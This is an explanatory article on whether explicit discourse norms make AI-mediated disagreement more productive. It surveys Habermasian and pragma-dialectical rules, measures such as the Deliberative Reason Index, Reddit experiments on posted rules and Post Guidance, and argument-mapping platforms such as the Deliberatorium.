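# Do explicit discourse norms make AI-mediated disagreement more productive?

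## Discourse norms, AI mediators and what counts as productive disagreement

An explicit discourse norm is a stated rule about how people should argue, not what they should conclude. Examples include "restate your opponent's view before you answer it", "give a reason when someone asks for one", "criticise the claim, not the person" and "say what would change your mind". A rule against questioning a particular policy is not a discourse norm in this sense, because it settles part of the conclusion in advance.

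Most conversation follows unstated norms. People tend to spell them out when strangers have to argue about something divisive. Moderators pin rules to the top of an online forum, facilitators read out ground rules at the start of a citizens' assembly (randomly selected citizens who study a policy question and make recommendations), and programmers build a sequence of steps into debating software. More recently, designers have given such rules to AI systems that help people word their messages, run group discussions or draft statements that a divided group might sign. The designers hope to encourage deliberation, which is discussion in which people weigh reasons and information before forming or revising a judgment. Whether explicit norms help depends on the rule, what the AI does with it, and what counts as help.

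### Where the rules come from

Most of these rules descend from discourse ethics, the moral theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). Habermas distinguished strategic action from communicative action. In strategic action, a speaker arrives with a fixed goal and tries to induce or pressure others into serving it. In communicative action, speakers look for an understanding they can share, and each stays open to revising their own aims on hearing better reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* illustrates the difference with a snowy country road, which gets cleared whether neighbours talk and agree to take turns or a rich recluse hints to the mayor that a campaign donation depends on it.

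Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for the open argument about what is true or right that people must turn to when everyday understanding breaks down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out three levels of rules for it. The lowest level consists of rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. The second requires sincerity and accountability, so speakers assert only what they believe and either justify it on request or explain why they won't. The top level protects the discussion from coercion and inequality, using a list of rules Habermas borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No pressure from inside or outside the discussion may stop anyone from using these rights.

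Habermas thought that anyone who argues in earnest already presupposes these rules, so he was not proposing them as a code of conduct to post for participants. On his view, a speaker who denies them falls into a kind of self-contradiction, like someone who says "it is raining but I don't believe it". He also tried to derive a universal moral principle from the rules, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any of his followers and none of his critics think the derivation works. This failure matters little to someone designing a forum, because a rule can help people argue whether or not it follows from the nature of speech, and experiments can test whether it helps.

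Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, came closer to writing norms that one could post. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) traces their theory, pragma-dialectics, to the 1970s and to Karl Popper's critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows when people expose claims to criticism. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst described an ideal "critical discussion" in four stages. The parties establish that they differ, agree on rules and starting points, exchange arguments and objections, and then judge how far they have resolved the difference.

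Ten rules govern these stages. ICAR, a French research laboratory that studies language and interaction, presents them as the "commandments" of a code of conduct for reasonable discussants. Under the first, nobody may prevent others from advancing or questioning a standpoint. The second requires anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it on request. The third requires an attack to address the standpoint the other side actually advanced, which rules out the straw man. Later rules forbid presenting a disputed premise as common ground and require each party to read the other's words carefully. In this theory, a fallacy is a breach of any of these rules.

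The ninth rule is the awkward one because it requires somebody to give way. If a defence fails, the speaker must withdraw the standpoint, and if it succeeds conclusively, the opponent must withdraw the doubt. That suits a dispute about whether a bridge will bear a load much better than one about whether a village's access to town matters more than a rainforest. LibreTexts' *Pragma Dialectics A Fancy Word for a Close Look at Argumentation*, a chapter in an open textbook, acknowledges that the rules belong to a utopian world where everyone is calm and would rather resolve the argument than win it.

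### What an AI mediator does

An AI mediator is any AI system that designers put between people who disagree in order to improve their exchange. It can occupy three different positions, and the dispute over the Bloomfield Track helps to tell them apart. The track is a crude road through the Daintree rainforest in far north Queensland, Australia. Some people wanted it for access to remote communities, and others wanted it closed to protect the forest and the reefs below. In 2000, twelve citizens spent four days discussing its future, without any AI.

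An AI coach would have worked privately with one person at a time. If someone was drafting an irritated reply to a supporter of the road, the coach might have suggested first acknowledging the long drive to the nearest hospital, or asked what evidence would change the writer's mind. An AI facilitator would have taken part in the meeting, prompting people who had not spoken, summarizing and managing turns. A statement-writer would have collected all twelve opinions and drafted a common-ground statement, a text written to win endorsement from people with different views. The Habermas Machine is the best-known system of this last type.

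A norm such as "represent the other side fairly" has different effects depending on the AI's role. A coach applies it to a message before anyone else reads it, so the recipient may not know that a machine helped make the message courteous. A facilitator applies it to live discussion, which influences who speaks and what the group remembers. A statement-writer applies it to the text that will represent the whole group, where the choice between "some members" and "a minority" may matter a lot.

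An AI that argues for a side is an advocate, not a mediator. If a campaign builds a chatbot to persuade people that the track should close, the campaign has picked the conclusion before anyone speaks and is, in Habermas's terms, acting strategically. A mediator's designers should be indifferent to which option people choose. A rough test is to swap the parties' positions and see whether the system treats them differently. The boundary is not clean, though. A summary that drops one side's best argument helps the other side, as an advocate would, even if nobody intended it. And a system tuned to produce as much agreement as possible also has a fixed goal, though it favours no side.

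### What "productive" can mean

Two people who both call an hour's argument about the track productive might mean that they felt understood, that they now understand the other person accurately, that they heard better reasons, that they dislike each other less, or that their positions have moved closer. An official waiting for the result might mean that the group reached a better decision. Any of these can improve while another gets worse.

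Among the signs of productive disagreement, feeling understood and being understood are the two most likely to diverge. Researchers measure the feeling by asking the speaker to rate it. They measure accuracy by asking the listener to predict the speaker's views, then comparing the prediction with the speaker's own answers. A good paraphrase is ordinarily evidence that the listener has listened, but it is weaker evidence when an AI coach helps write the reply, because the coach can supply a warm and exact paraphrase for a listener who has taken in none of what the speaker said.

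Better reasons don't necessarily bring people together, since someone who learns to defend a position well may hold it more firmly. Opinion change is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of productive disagreement. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) point out that people also change their opinions for reasons unrelated to deliberation, as when members of a group talk each other into a more extreme view. People can also converge because they defer to a confident speaker or get tired.

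Better decisions are the hardest result to establish. If a question has a checkable answer, researchers can compare the group's answer with it. But there is no such answer to whether a road through a World Heritage forest should be closed, so a researcher who calls one decision better needs a standard from outside the discussion.

Two of these meanings have technical names. Attitude polarization is the distance between people's positions on an issue. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political group, regardless of how far apart the groups are on issues. Either can change without the other, so success in reducing one is not evidence about the other. Suppose that supporters of the track average 8 on a ten-point scale of support and opponents average 2, and that each camp rates the other at 20 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If a discussion leaves the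 averages at 8 and 2 but raises the ratings to 45, affective polarization has fallen and attitude polarization has not changed. Conversely, two parties may move towards the same tax policy while their voters still loathe each other.

### Scoring how people talk

Researchers who want to grade the discussion itself often use the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for analyzing parliamentary debates. Coders score what each speaker said for justification (whether the speaker gives reasons), respect, constructive politics (whether the speaker looks for a way forward) and engagement with opposing positions. The index clearly draws on Habermas, and its criteria closely match common discourse norms. If a forum posts a rule about giving reasons, for example, coders can check whether people gave more of them.

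Software can now do much of the coding. Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared several language models at the task and applied the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the platform X. They scored two sets of qualities. Type I covers rationality and civility. Type II adds emotion and storytelling, in response to a long-standing complaint that a narrow focus on logical argument favours people who have learned to talk that way. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users were ruder and more emotional, but they also engaged more with one another. Averaging these qualities would hide that difference, and a moderator who enforced only civility might reduce engagement as well as rudeness.

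More fundamentally, a discussion can score well without the participants reasoning together. Suppose that in a session on the track, a conservationist cites studies of the reef and a resident cites travel times. Each thanks the other, mentions the other's point, and returns to their own. Coders would rate the transcript highly even if neither had weighed what the other said. Niemeyer and colleagues object that the DQI mostly adds up qualities of individuals, whereas reasoning together is a property of the relations between people. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) adds that such scores don't show whose perspectives are missing. He also found groups of AI agents whose discussions scored about as well as human deliberation but produced much smaller gains in shared reasoning.

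### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

A discussion should be more than polite, but it need not end in full agreement. Critics of Habermas have long objected that groups often reach consensus by silencing someone. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) proposed an intermediate goal they called meta-consensus, in which people agree about the nature of the issue but not necessarily on what to do.

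They distinguish three kinds of consensus and give each a "meta" counterpart. People may agree on values, or only accept that the disputed values are all legitimate. They may share beliefs about what a policy would cause, or only accept that the disputed beliefs are credible enough to discuss. And they may prefer the same option, or only agree on which options are under consideration and how they differ.

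The Bloomfield jury shows how much a simple count of preferences leaves out. Before the discussion, Niemeyer and Dryzek identified four outlooks among the jurors, two of which favoured upgrading the road. "Optimists" put the community first and thought the road did no environmental harm. "Propitiatists" put the environment first, thought the road was harming the reef, and hoped a better surface would reduce the runoff. The two groups supported the upgrade for incompatible reasons, and their agreement could have ended as soon as someone showed that an upgrade wouldn't help the reef.

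The same case shows that a group can reach meta-consensus, agreeing on which considerations matter, while being badly informed about them. At the outset, the jurors all treated it as credible and relevant that erosion from the track was ruining the coral and that the track was important for quick access. By the end, they all responded negatively to both claims. They now worried more about the housing and commercial development that a better road might bring, and had noted an alternative inland route.

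Niemeyer and Dryzek used a separate term, inter-subjective rationality, for a further condition, which is that people should tend to agree about the options to a similar degree as they agree about the reasons. Flechtner includes this in meta-consensus, which then means a shared understanding of which considerations support which options. Two people who share that understanding can still want opposite things, but each can explain the other's preference.

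### Measuring it: the Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures this. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates roughly 20 to 40 statements about the issue (the considerations) and ranks a short list of policy options (the preferences). One of the Bloomfield statements was "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism". The options ranged from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land.

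For every pair of participants the researcher computes two rank correlations, one across the considerations and one across the preferences. A correlation of 1 means that the two people put everything in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means exactly opposite orders. The quantity of interest is the gap between the two correlations. Flechtner gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

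where $C_i$ and $P_i$ are person $i$'s answers on considerations and preferences, $\rho$ is the correlation, and the sum runs over all $n_p$ pairs. Put more simply, the index is one minus twice the average gap.

An invented example with three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, is enough to show how it works. They form three pairs, and only one pair changes.

| Pair | Considerations before | Preferences before | Gap before | Considerations after | Preferences after | Gap after |
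|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cleo | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Before the discussion, the gaps sum to 0.9, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3)(0.9) = 0.40. Nearly all the shortfall comes from Ana and Cleo. Like the Optimists and the Propitiatists, they rank the options fairly alike but lean in opposite directions on the considerations. Talking brings them slightly closer on the considerations and reveals that they don't want quite the same thing. Their gap shrinks to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.4, and the DRI rises to 0.73.

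Meanwhile, average agreement on preferences has dropped from 0.40 to 0.33. An evaluator who measured agreement would report that the discussion had driven people apart. By the DRI it went well, because each person's preferences now correspond better to their beliefs, which is a gain in meta-consensus.

The opposite case is as easy to construct. Suppose the original considerations stay the same but all three pairs move to 0.9 on preferences, perhaps because everyone is tired and a compromise is available. The gaps become 0.1, 1.1 and 0.8, and the DRI falls to −0.33 even though the group looks close to unanimous.

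Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to 19 deliberative forums and found that scores rose in 16 of them. Their statistical model estimates the average effect of taking part at 0.113, which is substantial given that most scores fall between 0 and 1. The Bloomfield jury was the extreme case, rising from −0.07 to 0.49. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, two deliberating groups improved, while a control group that only filled in the surveys did not. This is evidence that answering the same questions twice does not by itself make people more consistent. It is weaker evidence that the discussion, rather than the briefing material, caused the improvement, and the researchers concede that the effect of information is hard to isolate.

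Flechtner gives the range of the DRI as −1 to 1, but the formula can go lower: two people with identical considerations and exactly opposite preferences score −3. Scores from different surveys are not strictly comparable. Two studies can also report different numbers for the same answers, because *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers both the original formula and an adjusted one, which is the default. The index does not measure whether the considerations are true, how much hostility there was, or whether anyone felt heard.

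The DRI can also rise for the wrong reasons. If everyone conforms on both considerations and preferences, the gaps disappear and the score rises to 1. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that their participants answered in private, and that pairs who still disagreed about both also became more consistent. One of their own forums, on climate change, is a more troubling case. The firmest climate sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, and walked out once they saw that their views would not prevail. The remaining group's DRI then improved.

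## Posted rules, reminders and moderation in online discussion

The easiest way to introduce a discourse norm is to post it where people will see it. Most field experiments on posted rules come from Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 active communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, write its rules and remove posts that break them. Many use AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags posts matching patterns the moderators choose. Researchers can therefore show a rule in some discussions and not others, and compare the results.

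### How a stated rule could change a forum

Posting a rule could change who takes part in a discussion. Suppose the moderators of a local planning forum pin a notice asking people to criticise the proposal, not the person, and warning that personal attacks will be removed. A resident who expected abuse may now feel safe enough to join, while someone who enjoys trading insults may go elsewhere. A more timid resident may stay quiet for fear of breaking the rule, so total participation could rise or fall.

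The notice could also change what members think others accept. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what people approve of. A newcomer who reads three sarcastic replies will probably conclude that sarcasm is common there, but the notice is evidence that the community disapproves of it.

When rules are posted, some writers will delete insults from their drafts, such as a line about a councillor's intelligence. Moderators may also remove more of the uncivil comments that people still post, or remove them more consistently. That would make the page more civil without changing how people write.

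When rule-breakers leave after a notice goes up, the rise in compliance is easy to mistake for a change in how people behave. Suppose 60 of 100 comments follow the rules before the notice, and then the people who wrote 20 of the rule-breaking comments leave. If everyone else behaves as before, 60 of the remaining 80 comments comply, so compliance rises from 60% to 75%.

### A notice at the top of the thread

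The best-known experiment took place in r/science, where more than 13 million subscribers could discuss newly published research. Matias (2019), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes how he and the subreddit's moderators ran it for 29 days in 2016. Software placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen threads. In it, the moderators welcomed readers, warned that they would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and said that they had a team of 1,200. They also changed the subreddit's code so that they could not see which threads had the notice while moderating.

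Across 2,190 threads about journal articles, the notice increased comments from newcomers by 70% on average. It also made newcomers' comments more likely to comply with the rules, meaning that moderators left them up. Compliance rose from a baseline of 52.5% to about 61%. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes Matias's journal article as giving an "8.4 percent increase", which would bring compliance to only about 57% if read as a relative change, but Matias's own summary gives the effect in percentage points.

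Together, the two effects meant more work for moderators. If a set of threads would have drawn 100 newcomer comments without the notice, moderators would have removed about 47 of them. With the notice, the same threads would draw about 170 newcomer comments and moderators would remove about 66, a smaller share but a larger number. This rough calculation agrees fairly well with an earlier analysis of the experiment, in which Matias (2016) found that removals of comments from newcomers and regulars combined rose by 36.1% per ordinary thread.

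That earlier analysis also suggests that newcomers changed their behaviour and regulars hardly did. Compliance rose by an estimated 7.3 points among newcomers, against 2.2 points among all commenters. Newcomers wrote about 30% of the comments, so their improvement would account for nearly all of the overall gain. This would be expected if the notice works by telling people something they don't know. It could also work by attracting a different set of newcomers, and Matias could not separate the two explanations because his software observed only accounts that commented.

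The notice's effect may not generalize. In the same month, the experiment also included 24 live question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where a notice cut newcomer comments by 65.5%. Matias had not predicted this, and 24 threads is a small sample. The moderators also used a different notice for these sessions, which was longer, left out the number of moderators, and explained how students and academics could get a label showing their expertise. That explanation may have led other people to think the session wasn't for them. The reversal might therefore come from the wording, the length or the kind of conversation.

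The main result also replicated only in part. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2022 replication by Matias and collaborators, which found a smaller effect in r/science and none in two other subreddits. The replicators suggested that reminders may work best where a community has well-defined rules and publicizes them widely. r/science also had unusually strict rules, which newcomers often broke. It banned personal anecdotes, for example, so even a polite comment could be removed for including one.

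### Rules that appear while people write

Reddit's Post Guidance shows a rule to the person whose draft seems to break it, whereas a pinned notice shows every rule to every reader. Moderators specify a pattern and what should happen when a draft matches it or doesn't. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark. If someone types "Tell me what is your favorite dish!", the software explains the requirement and blocks the post until the writer complies.

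Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the Post Guidance feature over 63 days in 33 subreddits that had chosen to adopt it. They randomly assigned 97,616 people who opened the posting page either to write with the feature or to write without it. The two groups were almost the same size, so comparing their raw counts shows where posts dropped out.

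| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that were not removed rose by an estimated 5.8%. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 0.6% to 11.2%, so it may be very small. AutoModerator removals fell by 34.9%, a much clearer effect. Other users also reported posts 9.4% less often.

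Removals by human moderators did not fall, which is odd if people were simply correcting their mistakes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Some people gave up on posts that broke the rules, and others used the messages to work out how to get past the filter. For example, someone who learns that a word is forbidden can put a full stop in the middle of it. Among people who did submit something, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more posts removed by moderators. That comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the feature influenced who submitted, but it fits the explanation that some people were evading the filter.

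Posts written with the feature also drew 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes, which the researchers treat as signs of quality. Part of this gain may disappear when everyone has the feature, since posts from the two groups were competing for the same readers. I would trust comment counts even less as a measure of quality in a political forum, where a nasty post can attract many comments.

The rules in this trial were mostly about format and forbidden words. Pattern matching can detect a missing question mark, but not whether a comment is kind or represents an opponent fairly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that language models could handle rules that require such judgments, though moderators would no longer know exactly what the software enforces. An AI coach goes further by proposing new wording.

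### Reminders that changed little

Two later experiments used more general messages and found much smaller effects. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private subreddits, where they discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. In two subreddits, the researchers reminded members to "stay civil, respectful, and on topic" and to avoid harassment and offensive language, and switched on some of Reddit's built-in filters. In another two, they paid members $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. The last two were controls.

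The civility norm had no detectable effect on the gap between silent and active members, although the researchers had hoped that a more civil atmosphere would encourage people who read without posting to join in. Payment made participation somewhat more equal. The norm also had no detectable effect on how toxic the comments were, or on affective polarization, political trust or how much people thought they knew.

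In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) compared seven messages in a sample of 4,081 Americans. Each participant scrolled through 14 posts on subjects such as abortion and gun control in an imitation of Facebook's newsfeed. Just before entering the newsfeed, everyone outside the control group read one of the messages. Six of the messages each asked participants to consider one thing: what others would do, what others would approve of, what they themselves thought morally right, what was rational, other people's point of view, or their own reputation. The seventh asked them to let negative emotions cool.

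None of the messages significantly changed engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful posts, the researchers' model predicts 1.15 engagements per ten posts in the control group and 1.14 among people told to consider what others would do. For the least harmful posts, the same message raised predicted engagement from 1.65 to 2.77 per ten posts, and the messages about others' approval and personal morality raised it to 2.42 and 2.24, respectively.

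"Engagement" is the total of reactions, comments and shares, so an angry reply to a racist post counts the same as a share. A message could have turned some approving reactions into objections without changing the total. Celadin and colleagues also looked at reactions separately and found no reliable change for harmful posts. In an exploratory analysis of the comments, the reputation message was associated with more substantial and coherent replies to harmful posts, which is perhaps the closest result to evidence of better argument.

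### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Setting | What people read | When they read it | Were violations removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/science | A list of what moderators remove | At the top of a thread | Yes |
| 33 subreddits with Post Guidance | The rule their draft seemed to break | While drafting | Yes |
| Six political subreddits | A general request for civility | As reminders during the study | The norm was stated, not enforced |
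| Imitation newsfeed | General advice on how to decide | Once, before entering | No |

One explanation is that the political subreddits had little incivility to remove. Their comments averaged 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The same participants were also fairly polite elsewhere on Reddit, where they averaged 0.14, and most leaned left and agreed with one another. In r/science, by contrast, moderators were removing nearly half of newcomers' comments. This is a good explanation for the lack of an effect on toxicity, but a less convincing one for participation, because 189 of the 520 members never posted, and silent members were more likely to see the discussions as toxic. Measured and perceived toxicity were only weakly correlated, at 0.15, so a reminder could in principle have reassured people even where there was little abuse to prevent.

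The small number of communities is a more serious problem, because the civility norm applied to whole subreddits and only two received it. If one of them happened to attract a quarrelsome member in the first week, that might have affected hundreds of later comments. Oswald and colleagues saw their communities develop differently and acknowledge the limited statistical power. Their result is therefore weak evidence that civility norms do nothing, though it counts against a large effect among similar participants.

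Enforcement fits the pattern best. Moderators removed violations in r/science and the Post Guidance communities, but there was no penalty for ignoring the civility reminder. Oswald and colleagues suggest that enforcing the norm might have produced the effect they were looking for. But r/science moderators enforced the rules in every thread, with or without the notice, so Matias's experiment tested the effect of adding an announcement to enforcement, not enforcement alone. The failure to replicate the result in two subreddits is also a reason to doubt that announcing enforced rules is enough.

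The timing of a message probably matters less than it first appears to. A message shown while someone is writing is easier to act on than one read before scrolling, but Grüning and colleagues describe messages that worked at several different points. In an experiment on Twitter, prompts to reconsider an offensive draft led users to post 6% fewer offensive tweets. On Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, showing people guidelines before they joined a group reduced reports. On Facebook, reminding people of the rules after a removal improved their compliance over the next 45 days.

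The science and politics experiments differed partly in the kind of rule they posted. A newcomer who reads "No medical advice" knows what to delete, but two political opponents who read "Be respectful" have to apply their own ideas of respect, and each may sincerely think that only the other is breaking the rule. The newsfeed messages were vaguer still, since participants had to supply the norm themselves. The experiments also measured different outcomes. A joke about a physics paper broke the rules of r/science but would probably receive a low toxicity score, so the r/science notice might have looked ineffective by the measure used in the political subreddits. The most plausible reading is that posted rules work when they are specific, unfamiliar to the reader and backed by removal, but none of these experiments varied those features separately.

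### What members value and what researchers measure

Observational research on Reddit covers many more rules than the experiments do. Discussion of a subreddit's governance is most favourable where there are rules about who may take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity. Few of these rules are discourse norms. When moderators add a rule, members' opinion of how the community is run tends to improve immediately, but the improvement typically fades after about six months. The initial gain is also hard to interpret, because moderators often add rules in response to trouble, and opinion might have recovered anyway.

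Moderators' approval of a comment also doesn't show that its author understands the other side. Someone can follow every rule in a planning forum and still believe that all opponents of a housing scheme are snobs. Most of these studies measure conduct, such as whether a comment stayed up, whether someone reported it, or how toxic a program rated it. They don't test whether a reader could state the other side's view accurately.

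People can learn to follow a rule without adopting the attitude behind it. Grüning and colleagues describe a natural experiment in r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. After moderators removed their comments, users became better at avoiding wording that broke the rules, but their comments did not become less toxic.

The political subreddits come closest to an exception, because the researchers surveyed members' attitudes before and after the discussions. Across all six, affective polarization fell, but so did self-reported knowledge of nearly all the issues. Oswald and colleagues suggest that members may have become humbler about what they knew. The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so it can't show whether the discussions or the month's political news caused these changes.

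### Do civility rules silence the wrong people?

Some critics would object to civility rules even if they worked. Anger can be a reasonable response to injustice, and it shows listeners how much is at stake. A homeowner whose kitchen floods every winter may swear at the council, while the developer's consultant, whose own home is safe from flooding, calmly repeats a misleading figure. A moderator who enforces only tone will remove the homeowner's comment and leave the consultant's. Moderators also have to decide what counts as rude, and they may be quicker to judge unfamiliar opinions or ways of speaking as rude.

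*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) provides some related evidence from a survey of members of twelve political subreddits, which collected 439 responses about opinions that members considered acceptable to discuss there. People who thought they were in the minority kept quiet 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. People were less willing to share minority opinions in subreddits with stricter moderation, although the researchers had expected active moderation to make those opinions easier to express. They were more willing to share them in subreddits they saw as diverse.

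This supports the objection only in part. Zhao and colleagues measured content removal in general, not civility rules, and the minorities they studied were people with unpopular opinions, who may or may not belong to a disadvantaged group. A survey of this kind also doesn't show which came first, since moderators may remove more content in subreddits where members are already hostile to dissent.

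The best reply to this objection is that incivility also silences people, often the same people the objection is meant to protect. *Citizens Versus the Internet* notes that incivility can disproportionately affect female politicians and members of minority groups. Grüning and colleagues report that telling newcomers to r/feminism that harassers were a minority increased the newcomers' comments by 20% on average. Without rules, the people targeted most often would have to choose between putting up with abuse and leaving the forum.

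This reply justifies a narrow rule better than a broad one. Moderators can ban threats and personal abuse and still let the homeowner be furious about the council's decision, but if they demand a respectful tone, they may protect the council from the complaint. Explaining removals would help members see which rule is in force, and Zhao and colleagues recommend more transparent moderation for similar reasons. A human facilitator can also let the angry speaker finish and then ask what happened. The experiments can't show how often civility rules silence the wrong people. Matias could count the newcomers who arrived after moderators posted the rules, but couldn't tell whether they were the people most likely to face abuse.

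## Platforms that structure arguments and votes

Some platforms build discourse norms into their format instead of pinning a rule and dealing with the comments that break it. On an argument map, every entry holds a single claim, and its writer must mark it as supporting or opposing another entry. On Polis, people vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), displays a note under a post only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

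### One claim per entry

Most argument maps derive from the issue-based information system (IBIS), a notation that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel published in 1970. Mark Klein, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted it for large groups in a platform called the Deliberatorium. As Klein (2025) explains in *The Medium is the Message*, people post questions, possible answers, and arguments for or against an answer or another argument. They can also post criteria for a good answer and rate how strong an argument is. Each contribution goes directly beneath the one it addresses, and each idea appears only once, no matter how many people have it.

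Kialo, a debating website, works similarly but starts from a single statement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives the example "All public bathrooms should be gender neutral". Participants add claims for or against the statement, and then claims for or against those claims. On ConsiderIt, each person builds their own list of pros and cons, which can include points other people wrote.

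Suppose three residents are arguing on a town's forum about traffic in the market square. Priya writes that the council should close the square to cars on Saturdays because the fumes are disgusting, and that anyone who predicts trouble for the shops is making it up. Tom, who sells furniture, replies that nobody takes a sofa home on the bus. Lena asks where her father, who can't walk far, is supposed to park. Over the next day, a dozen people post that the shops will lose money. On a map, the same dispute might look like this:

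- Question: What should the council do about traffic in the market square?
  - Answer: Close the square to cars on Saturdays.
    - For: Exhaust fumes make the square unpleasant.
    - Against: Shops would lose customers who drive.
      - Against: When roadworks closed the square in June, the bakery's takings rose.
    - Question: Where would people who can't walk far park?
      - Answer: In reserved bays behind the church.

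Priya has had to split up her comment. The map has no place for her guess about other people's honesty, so to answer the shopkeepers she needs evidence such as the bakery's takings. The dozen people who worry about the shops can rate the existing objection, but repeating it won't make it look stronger. Lena's question gets its own branch, whereas in the forum it might have been lost in the argument about trade.

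Tom's objection about the sofa is harder to place. A moderator might merge it with the general objection about customers who drive, since both concern lost trade. But the merged entry would hide the fact that a furniture shop's customers need a van at the door, so the bakery's good month doesn't answer Tom's objection.

The format imperfectly enforces a version of two rules from pragma-dialectics, which require people to defend their own standpoints and to attack only standpoints their opponents actually advanced. People can still label a sneer as an argument against a claim, or attach an objection to a claim it doesn't address, so Deliberatorium moderators have checked posts before other users could rate them.

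Klein's main argument for maps is about incentives. In a forum, new posts push old ones out of sight, so people compete for attention, and being more extreme than everyone else is a reliable way to get it. On a map, a claim stays where it belongs even as it ages, and readers can see whether anyone has supported it. Klein expects people to gain more there by being convincing than by seeking attention.

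### Maps compared with ordinary forums

Klein tested this in a randomized trial with more than 400 participants in each condition, nearly all from the UK. One group discussed eight newspaper articles in a threaded forum, and the other discussed the same articles in the Deliberatorium. The articles covered subjects such as vaccine hesitancy and the return of Islamic State members, and nobody moderated either discussion. Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, gave the 915 forum posts an average of 0.19 and the 812 Deliberatorium posts an average of 0.14. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum.

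The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish Klein's explanation. Contributors to a map are supposed to write impersonal claims, and such text would score lower even if they felt just as hostile and cared just as much about attention. Klein also acknowledges that the program makes mistakes. It gave 4 out of 100 to a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert", and 76 to a sympathetic comment that repeated someone else's insult. Toxicity was low in both conditions, so the trial provides little evidence about forums where people are really abusive.

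In a three-week trial in 2012, supporters of the Italian Democratic Party debated how to reform the country's electoral law. Researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160, two using a forum and two using the Deliberatorium, according to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015). Of the 640, 373 logged on and 194 posted.

| | Forum | Argument map |
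|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as in the forum |
| Moderation during the debate | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Work to organize the ideas into a map afterwards | 160 hours | None |

The forum produced more redundant ideas, so the gap between 290 and 78 overstates how many more distinct proposals it produced than the map. The researchers still concluded that maps suit large groups that have plenty of ideas and need to test them, and are a poor choice for small groups that are brainstorming. Which platform saves moderation time also depends on the organizer's purpose. The forum saves 39 hours if the organizer only wants people to talk, but the map saves about 120 if the organizer wants a structured list of proposals and objections at the end. Most of the map's moderation took place in the first week, while users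 were learning to use it.

Accounts of the same trial differ on whether the map discouraged participation. Spada, Klein and colleagues, in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, found no significant effect on retention or activity. Calabretta (2018), in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, reports that the forum had more activity and that its users thought better of the collaboration, but that map users viewed and rated one another's posts more and made fewer self-referential arguments. Klein, Spada and Paulson later describe the map as less intuitive but say it produced more interactions, similar engagement and a more respectful tone. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether viewing and rating count as activity.

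These participants had also volunteered for a novel experiment, which academics ran with an online community of the party's supporters. Their average age was 48, and 58% had more than a high-school education. They were therefore more likely than most people to persevere with awkward software. Because they supported the same party, the experiment does not show how a map would work between political opponents.

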